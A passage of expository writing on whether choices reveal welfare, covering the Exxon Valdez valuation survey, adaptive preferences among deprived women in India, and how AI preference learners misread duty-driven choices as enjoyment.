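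If a is 0.2 and e is 0.5, this comes to 1.5 × w_A − 0.3 × w_B. Dividing by 1.5 gives w_A − 0.2 × w_B and leaves A's rankings unchanged. A mildly kind but envious person therefore makes the same choices as someone who feels no envy and simply wishes B ill, so a machine that learned only from choices could not disregard malice without also disregarding envy.

One argument for adding up people's whole preferences, whatever their content, rests on Harsanyi's theorem. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies it to a machine that acts on behalf of everyone. If each person and the machine have consistent preferences over gambles, and the machine never goes against a preference that everybody shares, then the machine must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. According to the post, any other method could make the machine choose something that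 is bad for everyone.

However, the theorem does not specify the weights, so it does not require double counting. A machine that gave A's utility a weight of 1 and selfish B's a weight of 0.5 would maximize their summed welfare, and it would not take 4 units from A to give B 3. For the two parents and their child, the same method requires a negative weight. If each parent's utility has a weight of 1, the child's must have a weight of 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 for the total to equal summed welfare. The machine would then reject the programme that all three want, but the theorem's condition about shared preferences forbids rejecting it. The machine's designers could follow Chang and have it carry out whatever everyone affected wants, and compare people's welfare only when they disagree. But it would then no longer maximize any single sum.

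## When people answer as citizens: putting a price on nature

Most Americans will never see Prince William Sound in Alaska, but many would pay to keep oil out of it. Economists call the value people place on something they don't use its *passive use value* or *existence value*. They can infer the value of fishing from the trips people take, but they can't infer passive use value from what people do, so they use surveys. In a *contingent valuation* survey, they describe a change, such as a plan to prevent oil spills, ask people what they would pay for it, and use the answers to estimate its value to the whole population.

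Analysts then count that value as a gain in welfare, as they do with other things people would pay for. Yet Resources for the Future's *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* acknowledges that passive use values may express simple stewardship, and adds that economists generally treat them the same way as the value of using a place. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann trace this practice to 1967 work by the economist John Krutilla and connect it with what Sen called "definitional egoism".

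### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Alaska's Prince William Sound. A federal court ruled the same year that the government could claim damages for lost passive use, and the State of Alaska paid for a survey to support its case against Exxon. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months designing the survey, as they describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003).

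Interviewers visited about 1,000 people across the United States for 40 minutes each. They explained that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds but threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that scientists expected the populations to recover within five years. They then described a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, which would prevent another such spill. Oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax. Respondents said how they would vote if the plan cost their household a stated amount, which varied at random:

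| Cost to the household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

The interviewers then asked respondents who had voted for the plan about a higher amount, and everyone else about a lower one. From both answers, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplying this by roughly 91 million English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. They deliberately kept the figure low, for example by counting "not sure" as a vote against and showing no photographs of oiled birds. Using the mean instead of the median would have given at least $4.9 billion.

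By contrast, the economists Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden estimated the direct loss from missed recreation at only about $4 million. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on spill response and restoration, then settled for $1 billion in damages and restitution.

Almost all of the $2.8 billion therefore reflects the concern of people who had not lost anything they used. Some may have been distressed by the spill, or may have enjoyed knowing that the Sound was unspoiled. Others may have felt no worse but thought it right to protect the birds. The interviewers asked people why they voted as they did, but the calculation counted every vote for the plan equally, whatever the reason.

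### Paying the same for more birds

People may be expressing a moral stand when the amount they say they would pay hardly depends on how much they would protect. Desvousges and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-contaminated ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Defenders of contingent valuation replied that respondents also read that these birds were much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the population, so the differences may have seemed small.

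Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, argued that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. They telephoned people in the Vancouver area and asked what they would pay each year, through taxes, prices or fees, for better public services. The first group started with environmental services in general, then said how much of that amount should go to preparing for disasters, and how much of that to rescue equipment and trained staff. The second group started with disasters, and the third was asked only about rescue. The average amounts were:

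| Service | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All environmental services | $136 | – | – |
| Preparing for disasters | $29 | $152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People would pay almost as much for rescue services alone as for all environmental services, including rescue. In a second study, Kahneman and Knetsch asked one group how much satisfaction they would get from contributing to various causes, and asked another how much they would pay for each. The satisfaction ratings predicted fairly well which causes people would pay the most for.

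In a published reply, *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, Nickerson (1995) points out two effects in the first study. One is that people value rescue services at $123 when they consider them first but only $14 when they consider them last. Economists expect some fall, because someone who has already agreed to pay for other services has less money left and may have less need for this one. The other effect, which is harder to explain, is that people offer similar sums for a narrow service and a broad one when each comes first. The economist V. Kerry Smith had argued in a 1992 reply that the questions were too vague for people to know how much of either service they would get.

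Carson and colleagues' survey described its plan much more fully. People were willing to pay more if they expected greater damage without the escort ships, and less if they doubted that the ships would work. This suggests that respondents considered what the plan would achieve, but it doesn't show that they expected to benefit. Someone who thinks it wrong to let seabirds die in oil has good reason to pay more to save more of them, and a person may answer carelessly about something that would benefit her. Sensitivity to the amount protected is therefore a poor test of whether people were thinking of their own welfare, though it is useful for testing whether they considered the question carefully.

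The link between satisfaction and payment also doesn't show that people pay in order to feel satisfied. A person who thinks famine relief is important will probably give more to it and be more pleased to have helped, whatever her reason for giving. In *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) interpret the dollar amounts more broadly, as expressions of how strongly people approve or disapprove of something. They argue that this explains why the amounts correlate with other ratings of the same issue, vary so much from person to person, and hardly change with the quantity of the good being valued.

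If people do pay for moral satisfaction, they benefit from contributing, not necessarily from the survival of the birds. A woman might be willing to pay $30 for escort ships only because she would feel proud of helping. She would not get that feeling if the oil companies paid instead, so an analyst could not count the $30 as her benefit from the ships.

The form of payment may affect how much this matters. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, an article in *Psychological Science*, tested a model of altruism in which people act on moral norms. It reports that the model explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. The Exxon Valdez survey used a tax, so fewer of its respondents may have imagined making a charitable gift, though people can also vote for a tax on principle.

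Interested parties funded work on both sides of this debate. Alaska funded the Exxon Valdez survey, and Exxon sponsored an influential volume of criticism. The oil company Chevron supported *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues, 1993), an earlier comparison of economic and psychological explanations, with a grant. This funding is a reason to examine the studies' designs closely, but not to dismiss their findings.

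### People who reject the question

About 18 percent of respondents in the Exxon Valdez survey objected, before being asked for their reasons, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the whole plan. They were willing to pay much less than similar people who did not object. Taken literally, their answers suggest they cared less about Prince William Sound, although some may have voted against the plan because they were angry about the spill.

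Carson and colleagues estimated that the median would rise from $30 to $37 if these respondents had answered like others with the same characteristics. With this adjustment, a protest no longer counts as indifference. But the adjustment replaces the protesters' answers with a prediction of what they would have said without their objection, and it doesn't show whether the plan would have made them better off.

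People resist questions about compensation even more. In economic theory, the right measure of damage that has already happened is the amount people would accept to put up with the loss, which is at least as much as they would pay to prevent it. Carson and colleagues asked about willingness to pay instead, partly because people tend to find it implausible that they could sell a public resource. A woman who refuses $1,000 to let a company pollute the Sound may mean that no sum would make up for her loss, or she may mean that the Sound isn't hers to sell, in which case her refusal implies nothing about her welfare.

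### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Economy of the Earth* that such surveys confuse two roles. As consumers, people pursue what they want for themselves, while as citizens they judge what their community should do. Sagoff asked his students about a plan to build a Disney ski resort in the Mineral King wilderness. Few wanted to visit the wilderness and many would have enjoyed the resort, but nearly all thought building it would be wrong. If Sagoff is right, asking the students what they would pay to stop the resort treats their view about public policy as a personal want. *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment* (Keat 1994) examines his case for keeping the two roles apart.

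Nyborg (2000), in *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus*, turns the distinction into a formal model. Each person ranks outcomes by a personal well-being function when they see themselves as a consumer, and by a subjective social welfare function, which represents their view of what is good for society, when they see themselves as a citizen. The meaning of a stated amount therefore depends on which function the person used.

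A simplified example shows why this matters for adding up answers. Suppose a plan is worth b_i dollars to household i, and each of n households would pay the same tax, t. A consumer supports the plan if

*b_i ≥ t.*

An impartial citizen, who gives a dollar's benefit equal weight whoever receives it, supports the plan if

*(b_1 + b_2 + … + b_n) ÷ n ≥ t.*

Let there be 100 households. Twenty fish in a bay and would each gain $90 from protecting it, and the other 80 would gain nothing. The true total is 20 × $90 = $1,800, or an average of $18. The survey can produce very different totals:

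- If everyone answers as a consumer, 20 households would pay $90 and 80 would pay nothing, for a total of $1,800.
- If everyone answers as a well-informed citizen, all 100 would pay $18. The total is again $1,800, but the $18 from a household that doesn't fish is its estimate of the average benefit and not a gain of its own.
- If the fishing households answer as consumers and the rest as citizens, the total is $1,800 + 80 × $18 = $3,240, because the second group's answers count the first group's benefits again.

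The error could be much larger if the survey asked for voluntary gifts. An impartial citizen who believed that she alone could save the bay would be willing to give as much as $1,800, if she had it, because the other households would gain that much. A hundred such answers would total $180,000.

These citizens care only about the welfare of the households. A real citizen might also care about the birds for their own sake, or think that people have a duty to leave wild places alone. Her answer would not be an estimate of anyone's dollar benefit, and a total that included it would be even harder to interpret. In the Exxon Valdez survey, people with higher incomes were willing to pay more, as one would expect of consumers, but there is no obvious reason to give more weight to a richer citizen's opinion about what is right.

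### Whether principled answers belong in the total

In *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), a chapter in the volume that Exxon sponsored, the economist Paul Milgrom argued that existence values belong in cost-benefit analysis only if they reflect people's own economic interests, and not altruism, duty or moral obligation. Including concern for other people can count the same benefits twice, and someone who answers from duty may expect no benefit.

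The double-counting argument doesn't apply to concern for the birds themselves, because an analyst who adds up human welfare hasn't counted the birds' interests. But that doesn't make protecting the birds a benefit to the person who wants them protected. If birds have welfare, the analyst could try to include it directly, and people's willingness to pay would be a strange way to measure it.

Sen criticized the method in 1995 for treating the protection of nature like a purchase in a shop. What I will pay for toothpaste doesn't normally depend on what you pay, but what I will contribute towards saving a coastline may well depend on whether others contribute, because I see it as a shared responsibility and know that I can't save it alone. Someone who would gladly pay her share of a national effort might pay nothing if everyone else refused, and neither amount would be the price she puts on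 a clean coast.

The Exxon Valdez survey avoids part of this problem, because interviewers told people that everyone would bear some of the cost. Its designers also had a technical reason to use a vote. If the government can make people pay once a plan passes, a respondent can generally do no better than vote for the plan if she prefers it at the stated cost, and against it otherwise. But a referendum also encourages people to think as citizens, so it gives better evidence of whether they support a policy and may give worse evidence of whether they would benefit from it.

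Defenders of contingent valuation reply that a policy people are willing to pay for is worth something to them, whatever their motive. Hanemann, who helped design the Exxon Valdez survey, pointed out that economists estimating demand for fish never left out Catholics who ate it on Fridays out of duty. Carson and colleagues add that ignoring passive use would in effect let companies damage protected places at little or no cost.

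Hanemann is right that an economist predicting fish sales should include everyone who buys fish. But an analyst who reports a gain in welfare has to assume something about whether Catholics would have been better off with beef, which an economist predicting their purchases doesn't need to do. Carson and colleagues have a good argument for making polluters pay, but a government can have reasons to do that other than compensating people for lost welfare.

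The distinction matters when a policy harms someone. Suppose a million people would each pay $5 to save a forest because they think it right, though saving it wouldn't make any of them feel better, and the policy costs 1,000 loggers $4,000 each. An analyst who counts the $5 million as a benefit will report a net gain of $1 million, even though welfare has fallen by the equivalent of $4 million. Saving the forest may still be right, and the million people may be entitled to decide so by a vote, but the loggers could reasonably object to being told that others gained more than they lost.

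Hart and Latacz-Lohmann propose using such surveys to evaluate realistic policy packages directly, rather than to infer a price for nature. An analyst could then report that 52 percent of respondents supported the escort ships at $30 per household. That result would help a government decide whether to pay for the ships, whatever respondents' reasons for their votes.

### What governments tell their analysts

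In the United States, the main guidance on assessing regulations is the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4. The office replaced its 2003 version in November 2023 but, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, rescinded the new version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one.

The 2003 Circular allows analysts to count existence values as benefits, including values estimated from surveys. Its advice about concern for other people broadly agrees with Bergstrom's and Jones-Lee's results: analysts don't need to measure general concern for others' welfare, but they should consider selective concern in both benefits and costs. The Circular also recommends designing surveys to measure how much a person values something, rather than general attitudes such as a warm glow. But a careful respondent might be willing to pay exactly $30 to protect seabirds only because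 she thinks it right. Her answer can meet that recommendation, and analysts will still count it as a personal benefit.

British officials follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), which the Treasury rewrote in February 2026 and updated in October with a new approach to discounting future costs and benefits. In its announcement of the rewrite, *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts*, the Treasury explains that officials must not use the ratio of benefits to costs as a pass-or-fail test, and that ministers should see a fuller assessment of a proposal's effects. The change was mainly meant to help regions that had received too little investment, but it also makes it easier for a minister to protect a seabird colony on moral grounds without first showing that the protection is worth enough money to the public.

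## Sacrifices shaped by deprivation and social role

The Americans who said they would pay to protect Prince William Sound could have refused without suffering for it, and Mira could have used her ticket. Many people who put others first have fewer options, or grew up in a role that gives them little say. Suppose Sunita lives in a poor village in northern India and cooks for her husband, his parents and three children. She serves everyone else first and eats what remains, which is often too little. When a health worker asks about this, she says she needs less than the others.

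An economist who infers welfare from choice would conclude that eating last suits her. But at least four explanations fit what the health worker has seen and heard:

- *Commitment.* Sunita would like a bigger meal and knows that going without harms her, but she thinks the children should have the food, and she still thinks so when she reflects on it.
- *Shrunken desire.* She has had so little prospect of a full meal that she has stopped wanting one.
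- *Family-centred belief.* She does not think of herself as having interests apart from her family's. If they have eaten well, she thinks that she is doing well.
- *Fear.* She would eat with the others if she could, but her husband would hit her for it.

Several of these may be true of her at once. She may also believe that women need less food than they actually do, a mistake that a nutrition lesson could correct.

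### What each explanation implies for her welfare

If Sunita acts from commitment, she is in Mira's position, but with more at stake because she loses food she needs. Seeing the children well fed may please her, but her choice does not show that this pleasure makes up for the hunger.

Theories that define welfare by what people want face a serious problem when people come to want less. In the simple version that Heathwood set out, a frustrated desire lowers welfare by an amount equal to its intensity. If Sunita wants a full meal with intensity 10 and never gets one, she loses 10. If her desire fades to 2, she loses only 2, so the theory implies that she is 8 units better off on the same diet. She may well suffer less from longing, but she is just as undernourished. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes Sen's remark that someone ill-fed, unsheltered and ill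 can still rank high in happiness if he has learned to have "realistic" desires.

If Sunita's belief is centred on her family, she is trying to do what is best for the household, and she may be good at it. But neither her choice nor her answer to the health worker is evidence about her own welfare.

A woman who acts from fear may be choosing entirely in her own interest. Suppose that Sunita values a meal with the family at 6, eating last at 2, and a beating at −9. If her husband will beat her for eating with the family, she gets 6 − 9 = −3 by joining them and 2 by waiting, so she waits. An analyst can infer from this that eating last is better for her than eating with the family and being beaten, but not that it is better than eating with them in safety, because her husband has removed that option.

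### Elster's grapes and Nussbaum's list

Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when deprivation or restricted options have shaped it. The social theorist Jon Elster gave the most precise account in 1982, using the fable of a fox who wants some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they are sour. In Elster's sense, a person's preference is adaptive if an unconscious process has adjusted it to what she can get. *Reasoning about Development* (Wells 2013) gives the example of an applicant who is rejected by a prestigious university and then genuinely prefers not to go. If the university later offers him a place, his old desire soon returns. Elster thought this reversibility distinguished adaptation from learning, since someone who has learned that a university is bad still won't want to go after getting an offer.

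He also proposed a test under which necessity cannot have shaped a person's desire to do something if she is free to do it and free not to. Mira would pass, since she had both a ticket and an aunt. Sunita would fail if she would be beaten for eating earlier, but failing doesn't show that her desire is adaptive, because people can want for good reasons what they would have had to accept anyway.

The philosopher Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, objects that Elster's account includes too much. Children give up the wish to fly like birds, and short adults stop hoping to play professional basketball, and they are probably better off for adjusting to what is possible. Elster's account also leaves out many of the cases that matter most for women, because it requires that a person once wanted what she gave up, as the fox wanted the grapes. A girl who has eaten after her brothers since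 she was three may never have wanted anything else.

Nussbaum's solution is to list central capabilities, things everyone is entitled to be able to do or be, such as being well nourished and safe from violence. If ignorance, injustice or blind habit has led someone to prefer going without one of these, Nussbaum would give that preference no weight when a society chooses its basic principles. People are entitled to the capability but don't have to use it, so someone with plenty of food may fast. However, a society should not treat a hungry woman's contentment as a reason to leave her without food.

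She describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came to their village, they apparently felt no anger about their condition and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government, demanding clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker, and they would not have chosen to return to their old way of life. A critic could say that the programme had simply persuaded them to adopt its organizers' values, which is hard to rule out from their approval alone because people usually approve of views they have been persuaded to hold. The case that they had adapted to deprivation is stronger here because they had been short of food and clean water all along, whatever they thought about it.

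Nussbaum's list helps a government decide what to provide, but it is less useful for finding out why Sunita eats last. A woman who acts from commitment and a woman who has come to want less both lack the capability to be well nourished. Nussbaum would give both access to enough food, and we could tell them apart only by what they did next.

### Sen's account of bargaining at home

Sen (1987; final version 1990) explains in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* how a woman's view of her own interests can affect what she gets. Husband and wife both gain by living together, so they have a reason to cooperate, but their interests conflict over how to divide the gains. Economists model this as a bargaining problem, in which the division depends partly on how each person would fare if cooperation broke down.

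In the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, the two people choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the breakdown position. Suppose that a couple produces 10 units of welfare together. If they separated, he would have 4 and she would have 2. When she gets w and he gets the rest, the product is

*(10 − w − 4) × (w − 2),*

which is largest when w = 4. They each gain 2 over separation, so she has 4 and he has 6. If she would have nothing after a separation, perhaps because her parents would not take her back, the same formula gives her 3 and him 7.

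Sen argues that the model leaves out how people perceive their interests and contributions. His first addition is that a person who attaches less value to her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal. We can illustrate this by returning to the original numbers and supposing that she counts each unit of her husband's welfare as half a unit of her own, while he counts only himself. What she perceives as her interest is w + 0.5 × (10 − w) if they stay together and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 if they separate. The product of their perceived gains is now

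*(6 − w) × (1 + 0.5 × w),*

which is largest when w = 2. Her concern for him has cut her share from 4 to 2 and raised his from 6 to 8. She is no better off than she would be alone, though she thinks that she has gained from the marriage. Sen offers no exact formula of this kind, and claims only that the effect goes in this direction.

Sen also adds that people tend to get more if others think they contribute more. He contrasts two studies of Indian women who earned money. Zarina Bhatty found that most women who rolled cigarettes in Allahabad had more to spend and more say in how to spend it, and most said that their families treated them better because of their earnings. Maria Mies found little such benefit among the lace makers of Narsapur, who worked at home. Merchants sold their lace on the world market, but the women saw making it as a spare-time activity that supplemented their husbands'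 work.

Sen also compares five regions of Africa and Asia, and finds that women generally live longer relative to men where more of them do paid or other "economic" work. In southern Asia, women's rate of such work in 1980 was 0.34 times men's, and their life expectancy was slightly below men's. In Africa outside the north, the ratio was 0.65 and women lived about 7 percent longer than men. But northern Africa had the lowest ratio, 0.16, and women there still lived 5 percent longer than men. Sen draws no definite conclusion from five regions, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of women's work from other regional differences.

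Some anthropologists argued that the idea of personal welfare does not apply in societies where a rural woman, asked about her own welfare, would describe her family's. Sen replies that illness and hunger harm a person whether or not she has a concept of personal welfare. He adds that "acute inequalities often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived". A woman who thinks it natural to eat last will not complain, and her silence helps keep the custom going.

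### What the widows said about their health

Sen's best-known evidence that deprived people understate their deprivation comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows in India tend to be especially deprived of food and health care, yet Nussbaum reports that only 2.5 percent of the widows surveyed described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 45.6 percent of the widowers. None of the widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two descriptions.

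The difference is too large to dismiss, but it has more than one possible explanation. The widows may have had such low expectations that they did not notice poor health, or they may have noticed it and seen no point in telling an interviewer. Nussbaum also mentions that privileged people may become unusually discontented when the person who looked after them is gone, so some of the widowers may have been reporting the loss of a wife's care. We would need medical examinations of the same people to show how much each group misjudged its health.

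Sen later made a similar comparison between Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar had much shorter lives and reported far less. Better schooling and more contact with doctors probably make people in Kerala quicker to recognize that they are ill. If so, a person's report of her health depends partly on what she has learned to expect, and a government that used such reports to decide where to send doctors would favor Kerala, even though people in Bihar die younger.

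### Women who see their interests clearly

The economist Bina Agarwal argued in 1997 that Sen gives too much weight to women's misperceptions and too little to their lack of power. Women who defer to their husbands in public often resist in secret. In South Asia, some quietly sell a little of the crop, hide rice, or pretend to be possessed by spirits to make demands they otherwise could not. A woman who hides rice knows that she has interests of her own. She defers in public because she has no land, little income and nowhere else to go.

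Agarwal also thinks that apparent altruism can be prudent. A woman who expects to depend on her sons and brothers in old age has good reason to put them first now, even if she cares mainly about herself. If Agarwal is right about Sunita, she needs property, a job or protection from violence, which would improve her position if the marriage broke down. The health worker does not need to teach her that she matters.

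This is a valuable correction, but the two accounts are compatible. Sen includes the breakdown position in his model, and Agarwal need not claim that every woman sees through the custom she follows. Secret resistance is good evidence about the women who practise it, but weaker evidence about their neighbours. Even a woman who hides rice for her children may still believe that her husband should eat before her.

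The development economist David Clark doubts that adaptation is common among poor people. According to Wells, Clark reports that poor people often say they are happy but can still describe and demand a much better life. In one survey, 90 percent of respondents who had no access to medical facilities said a person needs them to get by. But in the same survey, two-thirds of people living in shacks thought a shack was enough to get by, compared with a quarter of those in houses or flats. That looks like adaptation, although the people in shacks may instead have known from experience that one can get by in them.

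In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader challenges another part of the standard account. She warns against treating a poor woman's willingness to put others first as a defect of autonomy, as if she had no self of her own.

Khader thinks deprivation can lead people to prefer things that are bad for them. But a woman who accepts less food may be deliberately giving up some nutrition to keep her place in a family that she and her children depend on. She may also defer to her husband while standing up to her sister-in-law. In Khader's view, outsiders should ask whether a preference is compatible with a decent life and whether the woman would change it under better conditions, without assuming that she cannot think for herself.

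### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Sunita's behaviour at one meal fits all four explanations, but they make different predictions about what she would do if her circumstances changed. The predictions are rough, and assume that only one explanation is true of her:

| Change | Commitment | Shrunken desire | Family-centred belief | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food is still short, but nobody can punish her | Still eats last | Still eats last | Still eats last | Eats with the others |
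| The children have enough, and she can safely have more | Eats more | Shows little interest at first | Eats more if she thinks it helps the family | Eats more |
| She gets to know women who expect an equal share | Still puts the children first while food is short | Gradually wants more | Begins to talk about her own needs | Already wanted more, but may learn how to get it |

If a mother has considered how other women live and could safely change her habits, but still gives her own food to her children, we have good evidence that she acts from commitment. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a lifetime of training can also affect how she reflects. But training can affect how anyone reflects on their principles, so a test that required reflection free of its influence would be useless, because no principle could pass it.

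Household studies measure the harm from such sacrifices better than the motives for them. Payal Hathi, Diane Coffey and colleagues surveyed women by phone in three Indian states in 2018 and found that those who ate last in their households had worse mental health, even after accounting for social and economic status. Eating last may harm women by leaving them short of food, or it may be a sign that they have little control over their lives. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these women are generally content with the custom.

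Coffey estimated in 2015 that 42 percent of Indian women were underweight before pregnancy, compared with about 17 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Underweight mothers tend to have smaller babies, so a woman who eats less for her children's sake may be harming her next child. Telling her this would be another test of her motive. If she acts from commitment to her children, she has a new reason to eat more during pregnancy, but if she acts from fear, she may be unable to use the information.

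Economists have also measured what women will pay for control over money. Ingvild Almås and colleagues (2018) offered women in poor households in North Macedonia a choice between money for themselves and money for their husbands. A woman who takes $8 for herself when her husband could have had $10 gives up $2 of household income for control. The government had randomly assigned municipalities to offer a cash benefit either to mothers or to household heads, and women were willing to pay less for control in places that offered it to mothers.

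Willingness to pay is therefore ambiguous. A woman may refuse to pay for control over money because she already has it, because she has never thought of wanting it, or because her husband would take the money anyway. Paying is more informative, since it shows that she does not regard money in his hands as equivalent to money in hers. But she may want the money for her children's food, so paying does not show that she is pursuing her own welfare.

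Uzma Afzal and colleagues (2022) studied how much married people want to make their own consumption choices. Most participants were no better at guessing their spouse's preferences than a stranger's, and many ignored what they knew about the other person's preferences when choosing for them. Many would pay to choose for themselves, some even when they knew their partner had already picked what they wanted. This is a reason to doubt that a husband can speak for his wife's interests, even when he means well.

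Longer experiments can show whether preferences change as power does. Erica Field and colleagues (2021) randomly varied whether women in rural India had their public works wages paid into their own bank accounts and were trained to use them. Women who got both the payments and the training worked more than women who got only an account, and three years later they held more liberal views about women's work. The early increase in work suggests that some had wanted to work but lacked control over their pay, as Agarwal would expect. The later change in their views fits Sen's claim that earning money can alter how women see their role.

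### When low pay passes for proof of a calling

People make a similar inference about paid care. Suppose that a care assistant earns £24,000 and could earn £30,000 in an office. An economist may conclude that caring for people is worth at least £6,000 a year to her in satisfaction, so that she is no worse off than in the office. Economists call such a difference in pay a *compensating differential*. But if r is the value of her enjoyment and m is the weight she gives to duty, her choice shows only that

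*24,000 + r + m ≥ 30,000.*

If m is £7,000, r could be −£1,000, and she would be £7,000 worse off than in the office. She might also never have had a real offer of the office job, in which case her choice is no evidence about r or m.

Paula England, Michelle Budig and Nancy Folbre found in 2002 that care workers in the United States earned less than other workers, even after accounting for education, experience and many features of the jobs. This could be because care workers enjoy their work more, but it could also be because employers pay less for work that people associate with women, or rely on care workers' unwillingness to abandon their patients.

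Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson's 2009 study of zookeepers shows how enjoyment and duty can go together. They interviewed zookeepers and then surveyed nearly a thousand, most of whom had college degrees but low pay. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful and important, felt a stronger moral duty to do it, and were more willing to give up pay, comfort and personal time. The work rewarded them, but they accepted low pay partly out of duty, so their willingness to do so overstates the reward. Their sense of duty also left them open to exploitation by managers who knew they would not quit.

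Observers often treat sacrifice as evidence of passion. In experiments by Jae Yun Kim and colleagues (2020), people thought it more legitimate to ask passionate employees to do extra work without pay, partly because they assumed the work was its own reward. People also inferred that a badly treated worker was probably more passionate. An employer can therefore use a worker's passion to justify low pay while treating her acceptance of that pay as evidence of her passion.

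### Judging rich and poor by the same standard

When a surgeon leaves a lucrative practice to work in a refugee camp, people usually admire her principles. Few ask whether her upbringing has distorted her desires, though they are more likely to ask this about Sunita. But the surgeon may have learned self-denial from her parents, or fear what her church would think if she stayed at home. Knowing that the surgeon is educated and Sunita is poor is not enough to tell whether either woman endorses what she does.

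The surgeon can go home, whereas Sunita may face violence or destitution if she refuses, so fear is more likely to explain her behaviour than the surgeon's. This is some reason to treat the two cases differently at the outset, but the analyst still needs evidence about Sunita herself. Dismissing her commitment because most women in her position have little choice is the same kind of mistake as assuming that she is content because she does not complain.

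Honouring Sunita's commitment can also do harm, if officials praise her devotion but leave her hungry. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which includes pursuing goals other than her own good. Sunita may be fully responsible for a decision that leaves her badly nourished. Wells makes the same point with Gandhi's fasts, which a measure of nutrition alone could not distinguish from starvation.

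A government can decide to help her without knowing her motive, because she is short of food under all four explanations, but it has to consider her motive when choosing how to help. If she is committed to feeding her children first, extra food for the household may reach her once they have enough. If she is afraid of her husband, he may take the extra food too, and she will need protection or an income of her own.

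## What a preference learner infers from a principled choice

An official who wants to help Sunita can ask her why she eats last and come back later to see what she does when there is more food. A preference learner is a computer program that uses people's choices or ratings to estimate a numerical function, often called a reward function, which it then tries to maximize. When it learns from choices, it often has only a record of what people chose. Engineers use such programs to imitate skilled drivers and pilots, and to train chatbots. Edelman and Tan argue in *Modeling Socially Embedded Agents & AI* that the need for reward functions that can safely train AI takes researchers back to the debate, associated with Sen, about whether choices measure benefit.

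### From a record of Fridays to a number

Most preference learners assume that people usually choose what they rank highest, but not always. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality after a formula in physics. If U(c) is the utility of option c, the probability that a person chooses it is

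*P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c)),*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. Bernheim and colleagues used a formula of this kind to estimate how much weight people give to guilt and other feelings. With two options, it implies

*β × (U(visit) − U(concert)) = ln(P(visit) ÷ P(concert)).*

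The right-hand side comes from counting, so a learner can calculate the difference in utility without any information about aunts or music.

Suppose that Mira has a concert ticket every Friday, that a visit gives her 3 units of welfare and a concert 8, and that she chooses the visit nine times in ten. If β is 1, the learner infers that the visit's utility is higher by ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. This number predicts Mira's future choices well, but as a measure of welfare it has the wrong sign, because the true difference is 3 − 8 = −5.

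More data of the same kind doesn't help. After 100 Fridays with 90 visits, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.5 to 2.9. After 10,000 Fridays with 9,000 visits, it runs from 2.13 to 2.26. The estimate gets more precise, but it still isn't an estimate of her welfare. Changing β doesn't help either. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 doubles the difference to 4.4, and no positive β makes the estimate favor the concert.

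The formula treats Mira's ten concerts as chance events. Economists usually attribute such departures to influences they can't observe, such as a headache or an unusually good band. Machine learning researchers often suppose instead that people value some unpredictability in their own behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the standard versions of these two models imply exactly the same choices, so nobody can tell from the record which is right. Tan and colleagues object that people depart from the best option in systematic ways, and that their reasons for acting don't reduce to bare utilities. Mira's case supports this objection, since she passes up the more enjoyable evening for the same reason nearly every week.

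### Splitting the total between welfare and duty

Let w be the welfare Mira gets from the visit minus what she gets from the concert, and let d be the weight she gives to duty. The record requires only that w + d = 2.2, and very different people meet that condition:

| w | d | Whom this would describe |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | A niece who likes her aunt's company better than music |
| 0 | 2.2 | A niece who would enjoy both evenings equally but thinks she ought to visit |
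| −5 | 7.2 | Mira |
| 4 | −1.8 | A niece who loves visiting but feels she owes it to the friend who bought the ticket to go to the concert |

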